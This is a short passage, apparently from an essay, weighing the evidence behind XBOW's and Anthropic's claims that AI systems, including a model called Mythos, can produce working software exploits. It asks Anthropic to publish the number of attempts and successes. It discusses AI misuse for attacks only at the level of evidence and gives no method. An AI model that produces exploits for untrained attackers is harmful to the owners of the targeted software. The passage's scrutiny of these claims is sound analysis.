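XBOW's claim is easier to check, mainly because outsiders judged its reports and it published most of the outcomes. Anthropic's is closer to an anecdote because it hasn't published how many engineers tried. Mythos would be remarkably easy to misuse if 2 engineers tried and both succeeded, but if only 2 of 200 succeeded, an amateur attacker would usually end up without a working exploit. Once fixes are available, Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of attempts, the number of working exploits and the software targeted.
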